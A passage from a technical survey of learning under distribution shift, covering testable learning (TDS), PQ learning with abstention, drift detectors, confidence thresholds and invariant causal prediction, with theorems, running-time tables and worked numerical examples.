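The resulting error is at most λ + err_P(h) + ε. With λ = 2% and a training error of 1%, that is 3% + ε instead of 64% + ε. The sandwich also needs only a small average width, rather than a small average squared width, so the result covers more classes, such as logic circuits of fixed depth. The classifier h can be of any kind, including a large neural network, because the test uses only its outputs. The restrictions apply to H and to the training inputs.

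The precision the test requires is a serious obstacle. The published version requires every average to match within ε/(B·d^(2ℓ)), where d is the number of features, ℓ the degree and B a bound on the polynomials' coefficients. For d = 100, ℓ = 4, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the tolerance is 10⁻¹⁷, and estimating an average that precisely takes on the order of 10³⁴ samples. A more careful analysis could probably loosen the tolerance a good deal, since it is set for the worst possible combination of errors across all the moments.

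### Running times and lower bounds

The table gives running times for halfspaces and their intersections when the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian. "Balanced" means each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data. A tilde marks a bound that leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Classifiers | Setting | Known running time | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the origin | noisy labels, error of order λ + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε | none beyond polynomial |
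| Any halfspace | noise-free | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^Ω̃(log 1/ε) |
| Any halfspace | noisy labels | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε), for a stricter guarantee |
| k halfspaces through the origin | noise-free, balanced | (dk/ε)^O(k) + d·(k/ε)^O(k²) | none beyond polynomial for fixed k |
| 2 halfspaces through the origin | noise-free, unbalanced | d^Õ(1/ε²) | more than polynomial |
| Any k halfspaces | noisy labels | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) | d^Ω̃(log k + 1/ε), for a stricter guarantee |

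The algorithm in the first row is fast because if two halfspaces through the origin disagree on few Gaussian inputs, their boundaries meet at a small angle. Training therefore finds roughly the right boundary, and the test only has to check that few test inputs lie in the thin wedges next to it. The version for noisy labels still needs on the order of d⁴/(ε²δ) test inputs, or 200 billion for d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Without noise, a different test needs only about d/ε + 1/ε², or 1,100. Both figures ignore constant factors, and the second also ignores logarithmic factors.

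TDS learning is harder when the boundary is far from the origin, as in the example with v·x ≥ 6. In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) build test distributions that look Gaussian in every direction except a secret one. Along that direction, the low-degree moments match the Gaussian's, but a small share of the inputs lies far out. A TDS learner must reject these distributions and accept the true Gaussian, so it has to detect the secret direction. For SQ algorithms, this is as hard as in the classification problem of Bubeck and colleagues.

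This lower bound applies when d is at most of order ε^(−1/4). With 100 features, the error must be around one in a hundred million or less, so the bound does not rule out a much faster learner for an error of 5%.

Requiring balanced labels removes the difficulty for a single halfspace, because its boundary then can't be far from the center of the training distribution. The difficulty remains for an intersection of two halfspaces, because one can split the training data evenly while the other cuts off a region where training inputs almost never fall. An ordinary learner can ignore the second halfspace, but a TDS learner has to account for it because the test inputs may lie in that region.

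For some classes, the amount of data needed is what limits TDS learning. Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of convex sets under a Gaussian to an error of 10% takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples once d is large enough, even without noise. At d = 1,000, that would be about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of convex sets to a fixed error takes only about 2^√d time, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

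### Moving the cost from testing to training

Many users of a pretrained model have far less computing power than whoever trained it, so a fast test can justify a slow training phase. For balanced intersections of k halfspaces without noise, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a test that runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. If training finds an intersection h very close to the true one, the two can differ only near h's boundary or far from the origin. The test therefore measures how many inputs lie close to each of h's k flat boundaries and how widely the inputs spread.

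This works because every point in a convex region that contains a fair share of the Gaussian has a cone of nearby points that are also in the region. A classifier that missed part of the region would therefore make enough mistakes on training data to notice. The test also accepts many distributions besides the Gaussian, including some with several peaks or heavy tails, so it rejects fewer harmless shifts.

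But training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε. For two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹³⁹ steps, ignoring constants. The method also tolerates a joint error of only about e^(−k/ε), which is two in a billion for the same values, so the labels must be effectively perfect.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that predict numbers. Soundness now requires a root-mean-square error of at most opt + λ + ε on the test distribution, where opt is the lowest training error of any network in the class and λ is the joint error measured in the same way. The theorem also assumes a bound on the size of the test labels, and the paper proves that some such bound is necessary.

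The test avoids listing monomials by using a kernel, a formula that gives the inner product of two inputs' monomials. For two images x and x′, (1 + x·x′)² is the inner product of suitably weighted lists of all 11 billion products of up to two color values, but computing it takes only about 150,000 multiplications. The learner draws reference inputs from both distributions and describes every other input by its kernel values with them. It then compares how much these descriptions vary in every direction on fresh training and test inputs. With 1,000 reference images from each distribution, the matrices in this comparison have 2,000 rows instead of 11 billion.

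The running time depends heavily on the kind of network and on the training inputs. Here k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, labels are bounded, and the networks' other parameters are constants:

| Network | Inputs within a ball of radius 1 | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid units | polynomial in d and 1/ε | d^poly(k log(1/ε)) |
| Single ReLU unit | poly(d)·2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(1/ε) |
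| t layers, any units with limited slope | poly(d)·2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k·2^(t−1)/ε) |

The results in the middle column also assume that polynomials of the training inputs rarely take extreme values. Their running times match the best known for learning without shift, so testing for shift adds little running time on such data. For Gaussian inputs, statistical query (SQ) algorithms need time d^poly(1/ε) to learn a single ReLU, even without shift.

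The sigmoid result is the most encouraging here because all its bounds are polynomial. Networks with general units are impractical at any realistic size. With ten hidden neurons in one layer and ε = 0.1, the bound in the last row is already about 2⁶³², ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Shift multiaccuracy

Without any shift, a guarantee of λ + opt + ε comes to only 3·opt + ε, so the known hardness of learning halfspaces to error opt + ε did not carry over to TDS learning. In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter target, the shift multiaccuracy error:

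$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)\ =\ \max_{f\in H}\ \Big(\Pr_Q[h\neq f]-\mathrm{err}_P(f)\Big)$$

If this is at most ε, then for each candidate f, the rate at which h and f disagree on the test inputs is at most f's error rate on the training data plus ε. The definition uses no test labels. Let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most err_Q(f*) plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on test inputs, and that rate is at most err_P(f*) + ε. The two errors of f* add up to λ, so the test error of h is at most λ + ε, a bound that no longer includes the term opt.

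If opt is 5% and the distribution doesn't shift, the bound falls from about 15% to about 10%. A conversion step then uses the learner as a subroutine to reduce the error to opt plus a term of order √ε.

That conversion also gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for the stricter form of TDS learning, where the best previous bound was d^Ω̃(log 1/ε). An SQ algorithm needs time d^Ω(1/ε′²) to learn halfspaces to error opt + ε′, and setting ε′ to √ε gives the new bound. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent in the lower bound rises from about 5 to 100, while the best known algorithm has an exponent of about 10,000.

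The algorithm keeps the Chow parameter test and changes only the training. It calls an ordinary learner repeatedly to build a randomized classifier with a small SMAE on the training distribution. The test then limits how much the error can grow on Q. The known running times for the older guarantee still hold, up to polynomial factors.

Stavropoulos also shows that this kind of TDS learning is equivalent to ordinary learning plus an identity test for H. An identity test accepts when P and Q have the same input distribution. Whenever it accepts, every classifier in H has nearly the same average output on both. The number of samples this takes depends on how well H can fit random labels, so rich classes such as convex sets need many.

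### Drift detectors

Practitioners usually monitor deployed models with drift detectors, many of which are two-sample tests that check whether new inputs could have come from the training distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values of one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy compares average kernel values. Another common method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

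These tests limit the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed, which corresponds to completeness, but they have no counterpart to soundness. Suppose the training inputs are ten independent fair coin flips, and a classifier is wrong only when all ten match. Its training error is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. If the ten coins always match in the test data, the error is 100%, but each coin still lands heads half the time. A test that checks one feature at a time will therefore miss the shift however much data it gets. Comparing products of two features would reveal it with little data.

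Stronger detectors would also catch this shift, but finding no shift with them still does not imply a bound on the error. A two-sample test with limited data may miss a change that matters to the classifier, and detecting every possible change can take a number of samples exponential in d. The same test will also flag changes in features that the classifier ignores when it has a lot of data.

Drift detectors have the advantage that people can already run them on real images and records, whereas the TDS learning results in this section are theorems. Stavropoulos reports no experiments, and the running times in the tables are bounds with unspecified constants. The theorems also assume well-behaved training inputs. Learning to abstain on single inputs instead of rejecting the whole test set is no easier, since Klivans and colleagues show that any learner that does this yields a TDS learner.

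One compromise is to use the test without its theoretical guarantee. An embedding with 512 features has only 131,841 products of up to two features, so comparing them, with and without the classifier's answer as a factor, takes little computation. This would be a reasonable way to detect drift, and it would respond to the classifier in use. The guarantee would hold only if low-degree polynomials sandwiched the true labeling rule in the embedding space, which nobody has shown for real data of this kind.

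## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Rejecting a whole test set is wasteful when most of it is familiar. If 95% of the scans at a new hospital resemble the training scans and 5% come from an unfamiliar machine, a doctor would want the model to make predictions for the 95% and abstain on the rest. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) formalized this goal in *Beyond Perturbations* as PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q.

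### Few errors and few refusals

A PQ learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, as in TDS learning. It returns a classifier h and a selector, which accepts some inputs and refuses the others. Let S be the set of accepted inputs and f the true labeling rule, which belongs to H and is the same under P and Q. With high probability, the learner must achieve

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\in S\ \text{and}\ h(x)\neq f(x)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

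P and Q may differ in any way. The limit on refusals applies to P because Q may have nothing in common with P. In the earlier example, where all training inputs are at a and all test inputs are at b, the learner should refuse every test input. In general, the refusal rate on Q is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so a small shift causes few refusals.

The error bound ε counts mistakes as a share of all test inputs, including the refused ones. If the selector refuses 90% of inputs, ε = 5% allows half of the remaining answers to be wrong. In general, the error rate among answered inputs is at most ε divided by the share of inputs accepted.

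The learner needs to see the test inputs in advance, because an adversary can find one ordinary-looking input that h gets wrong and fill the test set with copies of it. The learner can detect this only by noticing the cluster of copies.

### Looking for a rival classifier

The original algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data as well as h does but disagree with it on the test data:

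1. Use ERM to find a classifier h that fits the training labels.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If it disagrees on at most a fraction ε of the test sample, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.

Suppose each classifier in H gives label 1 inside some interval of the line and 0 elsewhere, all training labels are 0, and h always predicts 0. The true classifier could still give label 1 in any interval that contains no training inputs. If 30% of the test inputs lie beyond the last training input, Rejectron abstains there. If 6% of them lie in a tiny gap between two training inputs and ε is 5%, it abstains in the gap too. Few inputs from P are rejected as a result, because they rarely land in these regions.

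The error guarantee holds because f agrees with h on the training data and is therefore always a candidate in step 2. When the search stops, the accepted points where f and h disagree make up at most a fraction ε of the test sample. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round refuses a training example, so the refused region contains little of P. A version of the guarantee for a fixed batch of test inputs holds even if an adversary chooses the batch after seeing h.

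With n examples from each distribution, the bound on refusals is about √(8d ln(2n)/n), where d is the VC dimension, and the bound on errors is twice that. For halfspaces on 100 features, 100,000 examples from each distribution give bounds of 31% and 63%, and ten million give 3.7% and 7.4%. Without shift, the error of noise-free learning shrinks roughly as d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable for PQ learning in general.

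Step 2 takes the most computation. Rejectron builds an artificial dataset from the training inputs with h's labels, each with weight n + 1, and the accepted test inputs with the opposite of h's labels, each with weight 1. The rival is the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error on this dataset. Usually no classifier in H fits the dataset perfectly, even if the original labels had no noise. When a halfspace fits the data perfectly, linear programming can find it, but finding the best halfspace when none fits perfectly is NP-hard.

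### Reliable learning and the DNF barrier

Rejectron needs an oracle that tolerates arbitrary label noise, which is more than PQ learning requires. Kalai and Kanade proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that PQ learning is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to reliable agnostic learning, in which the learner must almost never make one kind of mistake.

Suppose a spam filter must almost never delete a genuine email. Among the classifiers in H that delete no genuine email, let c\* be the one that catches the most spam. A reliable learner must return a filter whose wrongful deletions make up at most a fraction ε of all email, and whose missed spam exceeds that of c\* by at most ε. It must also solve the reverse problem, in which missing spam is the mistake to avoid. These guarantees must hold even if no classifier in H fits the data well.

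A PQ learner can do this job. We give it the genuine emails as training data and the spam, mixed with some genuine emails, as unlabeled test inputs. We then delete whatever it refuses or labels as spam. The learner rarely refuses inputs like the training data, and the mixing ensures that it rarely mislabels them, so we delete few genuine emails. Since c\* fits the training labels perfectly, the learner must also succeed if c\* is the true rule, so it lets through little of the spam that c\* would catch.

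Slice-and-Dice, the algorithm for the other direction, trains a classifier and splits the inputs by predicted label. Within each group, it repeatedly uses a reliable learner to find a region that contains many test inputs and almost no correctly classified training inputs, and abstains on every input in it. With ε = 0.1, each group needs at most 46 rounds.

Without the split, H may contain no classifier that separates the new inputs from the training inputs. Suppose H contains the halfspaces through the origin in the plane, the training inputs are at u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The learner should refuse v and −v, but every line through the origin puts them on opposite sides, so no classifier in H separates both from the training inputs. After the split, each half contains one training point and one new point, which a line can separate.

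Reliable learning seems to be easier than full agnostic learning. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in some chosen set are 1. Learning parities from noisy labels is the LPN problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. When the labels are noiseless, a PQ learner for parities can refuse every input that is not a sum (modulo 2) of training inputs, because the training labels determine the labels of all the inputs that remain.

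But reliable learning is probably hard even for conjunctions, which are easy to learn in the ordinary noise-free setting. The evidence comes from a connection to DNF formulas, which join conjunctions with "or", as in "(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₅)". Suppose the true rule is a DNF with 100 terms. Each term is a conjunction with no false positives, and at least one covers 1% or more of the positive examples. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore find a rule slightly better than guessing, and boosting, a standard way to combine many weak rules, would turn such rules into an accurate classifier. So an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient learner for DNFs under any input distribution.

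Leslie Valiant posed that DNF problem in 1984, and Klivans and colleagues still described it as open in May 2026. The evidence for its hardness includes a reduction from random k-SAT, which *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) applied again in September. The refutation of ETH in October does not settle whether the problem is hard, because an algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still take far longer than polynomial time.

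### From rejecting test sets to refusing single inputs

A PQ learner easily yields a TDS learner, which can reject the whole test set if the selector refuses too many inputs. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the converse, that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. This direction looks much harder because a single yes-or-no answer about a test set doesn't show which inputs are unfamiliar.

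Suppose the TDS learner uses m test inputs and accepts 99% of the time if they come from P but only 50% of the time if they come from Q. If we start with m inputs from P and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by 49 points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 49/m points or more. Fixing suitable values for the other m − 1 inputs turns the learner into a test for the single remaining input. This test is very weak. For m = 1,000, it might accept inputs from P 60% of the time and inputs from Q 59.95% of the time.

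Boosting usually strengthens a weak test by reweighting the data. That fails here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted data and return a classifier instead of a test. The classifier would be accurate on the reweighted test distribution, but possibly not on Q. Klivans and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the input space into regions. They run the TDS learner on the training and test inputs within each region, with these possible outcomes:

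- The region contains almost no training inputs. The selector refuses it, which adds little to the refusal rate on P.
- The region contains almost no test inputs. Any prediction will do, because errors there barely count.
- The TDS learner accepts. Its classifier is accurate on the test inputs in this region, so the final predictor uses it there.
- The TDS learner rejects. Its rejection yields a new weak test, which sends each input in the region to one of two regions on the next level.

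Inputs that have passed the same number of tests share a region, so level t has only t regions instead of 2ᵗ. An input's number of passes behaves like a random walk with a slight drift, upwards for inputs from P and downwards for inputs from Q. After T levels, the drift has moved the two groups apart by about T/m, while random variation has spread each group by about √T, so the groups separate once T is well above m². Regions on the last level with few passes contain almost only test inputs, and the selector abstains on them.

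The conversion takes polynomial time but is far from practical. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it needs about 2.3 million levels and more than two trillion regions, ignoring constants. It is useful because it implies that TDS learning of halfspaces to error ε, for arbitrary training distributions, is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. In November 2026, *Beyond Multi-Index Models* described even the case of two halfspaces as an open problem. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) reports a sub-exponential-time algorithm as the best for that case.

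The difficulty remains even with a margin requirement, which means that no input lies too close to the boundary. The DNF barrier applies to conjunctions of bits, which are halfspaces with a reasonable margin. The assumptions about training inputs in the TDS theorems are therefore probably necessary.

The equivalence may fail when the training distribution P is fixed in advance. The conversion runs the TDS learner on P restricted to many irregular regions, and a learner designed for Gaussian data has no guarantee on a Gaussian restricted to such a region.

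### Filtering the test set

PQ learning becomes much easier if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithms for this setting that run in time polynomial in the number of features d for a fixed ε. They filter the test inputs using a method like the one for corrupted training data, and the filter works even if most of the test inputs are outliers. For halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs, the algorithms take time d^O(log 1/ε) without label noise and d^Õ(1/ε⁴) with noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent with noise is about 10,000 at ε = 0.1, compared with 100 for TDS learning.

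Their method requires sandwiching polynomials with a small average squared gap, and for some classes the only known polynomials of this kind have very high degree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues removed this requirement in May 2026 with Iterative Chow Filtering, which needs only a small average gap. The idea comes from the Chow parameter test for TDS learning, which compares averages weighted by the classifier's answers.

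Requiring these averages to match would be too strict for PQ learning. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and h answers 1 for positive inputs. Every test input is familiar, but the average answer is 1 on the test data and 1/2 on the training data. The filter therefore allows test averages to exceed training averages by a factor of up to R. It aims for a selector s, equal to 1 on accepted inputs and 0 on refused ones, such that for the relevant nonnegative polynomials p of low degree

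$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h\,p\,s]\ \lesssim\ R\cdot\mathbb{E}_P[h\,p],\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[(1-h)\,p\,s]\ \lesssim\ R\cdot\mathbb{E}_P[(1-h)\,p]$$

where h takes the values 0 and 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Learn h from the training data by fitting a polynomial, and refuse test inputs on which some permitted polynomial takes an extreme value.
2. On the inputs that h labels 1, and separately on those it labels 0, look for a polynomial whose average size is tiny on the training data but whose average is noticeable on the accepted test data.
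3. If there is one, find a threshold above which the test data have more than R times the probability of the training data, and refuse the inputs above it.
4. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each refused region has at least R times as much probability under Q as under P, so the filter refuses at most about a 1/R fraction of inputs from P. In the example with uniform inputs, the test density is at most twice the training density, so no region qualifies for refusal when R = 10.

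The running times below, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues list, are for a fixed error and refusal rate:

| Classifiers | Training inputs | Iterative Chow Filtering | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | random bits | polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
| Sign of a polynomial of fixed degree | Gaussian | polynomial in d | 2^poly(d) |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | log-concave | polynomial in d | none |
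| DNFs of size s | random bits | d^O(log² s) | d^Õ(√s) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | random bits | d^((log s)^O(t)) | d^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), for formulas only |

The DNF result is close to what ordinary learning achieves on random bits. It does not contradict the DNF barrier, which concerns arbitrary distributions. Klivans and colleagues had pointed out that circuits of fixed depth had an efficient TDS learner but no efficient PQ learner, and the circuit result provides one. These gains are mainly of theoretical interest. For a DNF of size one million, the exponent in the running time drops from about 1,000 to about 190, ignoring constants, but both running times are impractical.

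Label noise is costly as well. If the refusal rate on P is at most η, the error bound is

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}}{\eta}+\varepsilon$$

where λ_test and λ_train are the two errors of the classifier that achieves the joint error, and opt is the lowest training error in H. If all three are 1%, refusing up to 10% of training-like inputs gives a bound of 21% + ε, and refusing up to 20% gives 11% + ε. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When the best classifier is wrong on 1% of both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below 3.5%.

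### Asking for labels

Halfspaces become learnable for every training distribution if the learner can choose inputs and request their labels before it receives the test data. Klivans and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that never needs the test inputs.

A halfspace through the origin labels x by the sign of w·x, where w and x have length 1. To estimate w, the learner asks for the labels of many Gaussian points and averages each point multiplied by its label. This average points approximately along w, so its direction gives an estimate ŵ. If ŵ is within 0.1 of w, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most 0.1, so they have the same sign whenever |ŵ·x| is at least 0.2. The learner answers on those inputs and abstains on the others.

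This approach would abstain on nearly every input if the training inputs all lay very close to the boundary. The algorithm therefore first applies a Forster transform, which stretches the data and rescales every point to length 1 so that the points spread evenly in all directions. If too many points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, it works within that subspace. In n dimensions, at least a 1/(4n) fraction of the transformed points lie at least 1/(2√n) from the boundary. The algorithm handles those points, removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest. With high probability, every answer it gives is correct.

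With 100 features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the published constants, the algorithm may run for 1,200 rounds and use about 1.6 trillion labels. A more careful version could surely use far fewer. A more basic problem is that the queries are artificial points, and a doctor can't diagnose a scan made of random noise. The method is better suited to cases where a program supplies the labels, such as replacing a slow simulator with a faster model.

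### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions, and one bad decision can take it into situations that the training data doesn't cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the situations in the test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the driver's steering commands.

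SeqRejectron follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and checks it against a few validators, which are other policies that also fit the demonstrations. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. A small number of validators is enough. For example, if we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool, the challenger has at most a 1 in 20 chance of disagreeing with the followed policy before any validator does. A game-theoretic argument extends this result to the worst-case challenger, so it also covers the expert's own policy, which is one of the possible challengers.

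Running Rejectron separately at every step would require a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the task's length, so a 1,000-step task would need a million times as many as a one-step task. SeqRejectron needs a number that does not grow with length, provided the total penalty for mistakes in a run is bounded. However, its guarantee covers only penalties incurred before it stops, so it leaves out the danger of stopping itself, which may be the most dangerous action available to a car on a motorway.

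### Confidence thresholds and unfamiliarity scores

Systems built on large models usually decide when to abstain by computing a score for each input and refusing inputs whose score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score may be the probability the model gives its top answer, or the agreement among several answers sampled from a language model for the same question. Out-of-distribution scores instead measure how unfamiliar an input is, for example by the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embeddings. These scores add little computation and work with models of any size.

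A threshold can provide one of the two PQ guarantees. If we set it so that the system refuses 5% of a large held-out sample from P, the system will refuse about 5% of future inputs from P, but this does not limit its errors under Q.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the gap with SelectiveNet, then a leading method for training a network to abstain. They trained it on eight lowercase handwritten letters. It abstained on 21% of new lowercase letters and misclassified 0.02% of the rest. When they made half of the test set uppercase, it abstained on 46% and misclassified only 0.81% of the rest, so it handled a natural shift very well. For an adversarial test set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet abstained on 24% and had an error rate of 76.78%. That error rate probably covers only the copies,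 because ordinary letters made up half of the set and would have kept the overall rate below about 66%.

Confidence thresholds can also fail without an adversary. In logistic regression, an input with a score of 2 gets a confidence of 88%. An input ten times as far from the decision boundary gets a score of 20 and a confidence above 99.9999%, even if it is far from all the training data. With a 90% threshold, the model would abstain on the first input, even if it resembled the training data, and classify the second. Plain ReLU networks behave similarly because they are linear far enough out along any straight line. Normalization layers, which most large models contain, limit the scores but do not make confidence match accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

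A threshold tuned in one place may not suit another. The sepsis model, for example, had very different thresholds at two hospitals. Detectors built for adversarial inputs also have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined.

A practical compromise is to use unlabeled test inputs without running the full PQ algorithm. In the letter experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and refused to label the images it clearly identified as test images. With a suitable threshold, this achieved low error and few refusals on both shifted test sets, because thousands of near-copies are easy to recognize as a group. The same approach would take little computation on a large model's embeddings. It would lack the PQ guarantee, as the example with u and v shows,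 and it might refuse every image from a new camera even if the model classified them all correctly.

A selector can also refuse some groups of people more often than others. For example, if a face classifier was trained on few dark-skinned faces, the selector may refuse those faces far more often. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if it costs more.

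## Finding predictors that stay the same across environments

Diverse training data is more useful if the learner knows where each example came from. A team with records from five hospitals can look for relations between inputs and labels that hold at all five, and ignore those that vary. The team hopes the stable relations will also hold at a sixth hospital, which the guarantee for group DRO does not cover. Researchers call this approach invariant prediction, and call each data source an environment.

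*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. In one environment, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand. In another, both figures are 70%. Body shape is an invariant feature because it has the same relation to the label in both environments. Background is a spurious feature because it helps predict the label, but by an amount that depends on the environment.

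Suppose that a classifier using only shape is right for 80% of the animals everywhere. If half of the training photographs come from each environment, a classifier using only the background is right for 82.5% of them. If the two cues also err independently, ERM learns a classifier that follows the background whenever they disagree. On a farm that keeps its cows on sand and its camels on grass, that classifier is always wrong, while one that uses only shape is still right 80% of the time.

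Minimizing the worst-group loss would select shape here, because the background is right only 70% of the time in the second environment. If the background were right 95% of the time in the first environment and 85% in the second, it would beat shape in both, and minimizing the worst-group loss would select it. An invariant method would still drop the background because its accuracy differs between the environments. The resulting predictor would be less accurate than one that uses the background wherever the usual pattern holds, for instance in a new environment where 90% of the animals stand on the expected background.

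### The linear model

Most of the theory concerns linear prediction. In every environment e,

$$Y^{e} \;=\; \beta^{*}\!\cdot X^{e} + \varepsilon^{e},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[X_j^{e}\,\varepsilon^{e}\big]=0\ \ \text{for every } j\in S^{*}$$

where X is a list of d variables and S\* is the unknown set of variables with nonzero coefficients in β\*. The coefficients are the same in all environments, but almost everything else may change. If the environments differ because something intervened on variables other than Y, then S\* consists of the direct causes of Y.

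In an example adapted from Gu and colleagues, X₁ is a standard Gaussian variable and Y = X₁ + ε, where ε has variance 1. A second variable, X₂, is an effect of Y. It equals 2Y/3 plus noise in environment 1 and Y/2 plus noise in environment 2, with the noise scaled so that X₂ always has variance 1. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
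| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1.33 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.20 and 1.20 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

Only X₁ on its own has a stable coefficient. But X₂ contains information about ε, so least squares on the pooled data uses both variables and cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.48. In a new environment where X₂ equals −Y/2 plus noise, the error of this pooled predictor rises to 3.39, while that of the predictor using only X₁ stays at 1.

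*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution in which the expected value of Y, given the invariant variables, is β\*·X, and in which the remaining variance of Y and the mean square of each variable are at most σ². Within these limits, the spurious variables may relate to Y in any way. Over this set, the coefficients β\* have a worst-case risk of σ², and any other β has a worst-case risk at least σ²‖β − β\*‖² higher. Checking whether a future environment belongs to the set requires labels from that environment.

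### Searching over subsets

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the first general method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. For each subset of the variables, ICP tests whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. It then returns the variables that are in every subset that passes. The true set S\* passes with a probability of, say, 95%, and whenever it does, every variable that ICP returns belongs to S\*.

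ICP can return too few variables to predict with. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, give an example where S\* is {1, 3} but {1, 2} also passes, because variable 2 determines variable 3 up to noise and no environment changes that relationship. ICP returns only variable 1, which is a cause of Y but is not an invariant predictor by itself. In other cases, ICP returns no variables.

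In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves that under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and none of its effects. The direct causes then form the smallest invariant set. Testing for invariance on real samples is harder. Two natural tests had error rates far from nominal, and the best still raised too many false alarms.

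The EILLS estimator of Fan and colleagues looks for β directly. It minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^{e}-\beta\cdot X^{e})^2\big]\;+\;\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq 0}\ \sum_{e}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^{e}-\beta\cdot X^{e})\,X_j^{e}\big]\Big)^2$$

The first term prevents the trivial solution β = 0, and the second penalizes every selected variable that is correlated with the prediction error in some environment. EILLS recovers β\* if γ is large enough and every set of variables that includes a spurious one has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough, and the estimation error shrinks at the best possible rate for ordinary linear regression.

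The condition can fail by coincidence. Suppose Y has variance 1, half of it explained by X₁. Suppose also that X₂ is Y/2 plus noise in the first environment and 2Y plus noise in the second, where the noise has variance 1 in both. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, and the squared error averages 0.5, the same as for X₁, so EILLS cannot distinguish the two predictors. But the squared error for X₂ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the error to be constant too, which rules out X₂.

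The obstacle for both ICP and EILLS is computation. EILLS penalizes only the selected variables, so finding its exact minimum means comparing subsets of variables, and 30 variables have about a billion subsets. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, exact EILLS took more than 10 seconds on 15 variables. If the time doubles with each added variable, it would take almost four days on 30 variables and about 11,000 years on 50.

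### Why no algorithm is always fast

Gu and colleagues prove that this difficulty is inherent in the problem, not just in the known methods. Even with only two environments and exact covariances for each, as if from unlimited data, it is NP-hard to decide whether any nonempty set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both environments.

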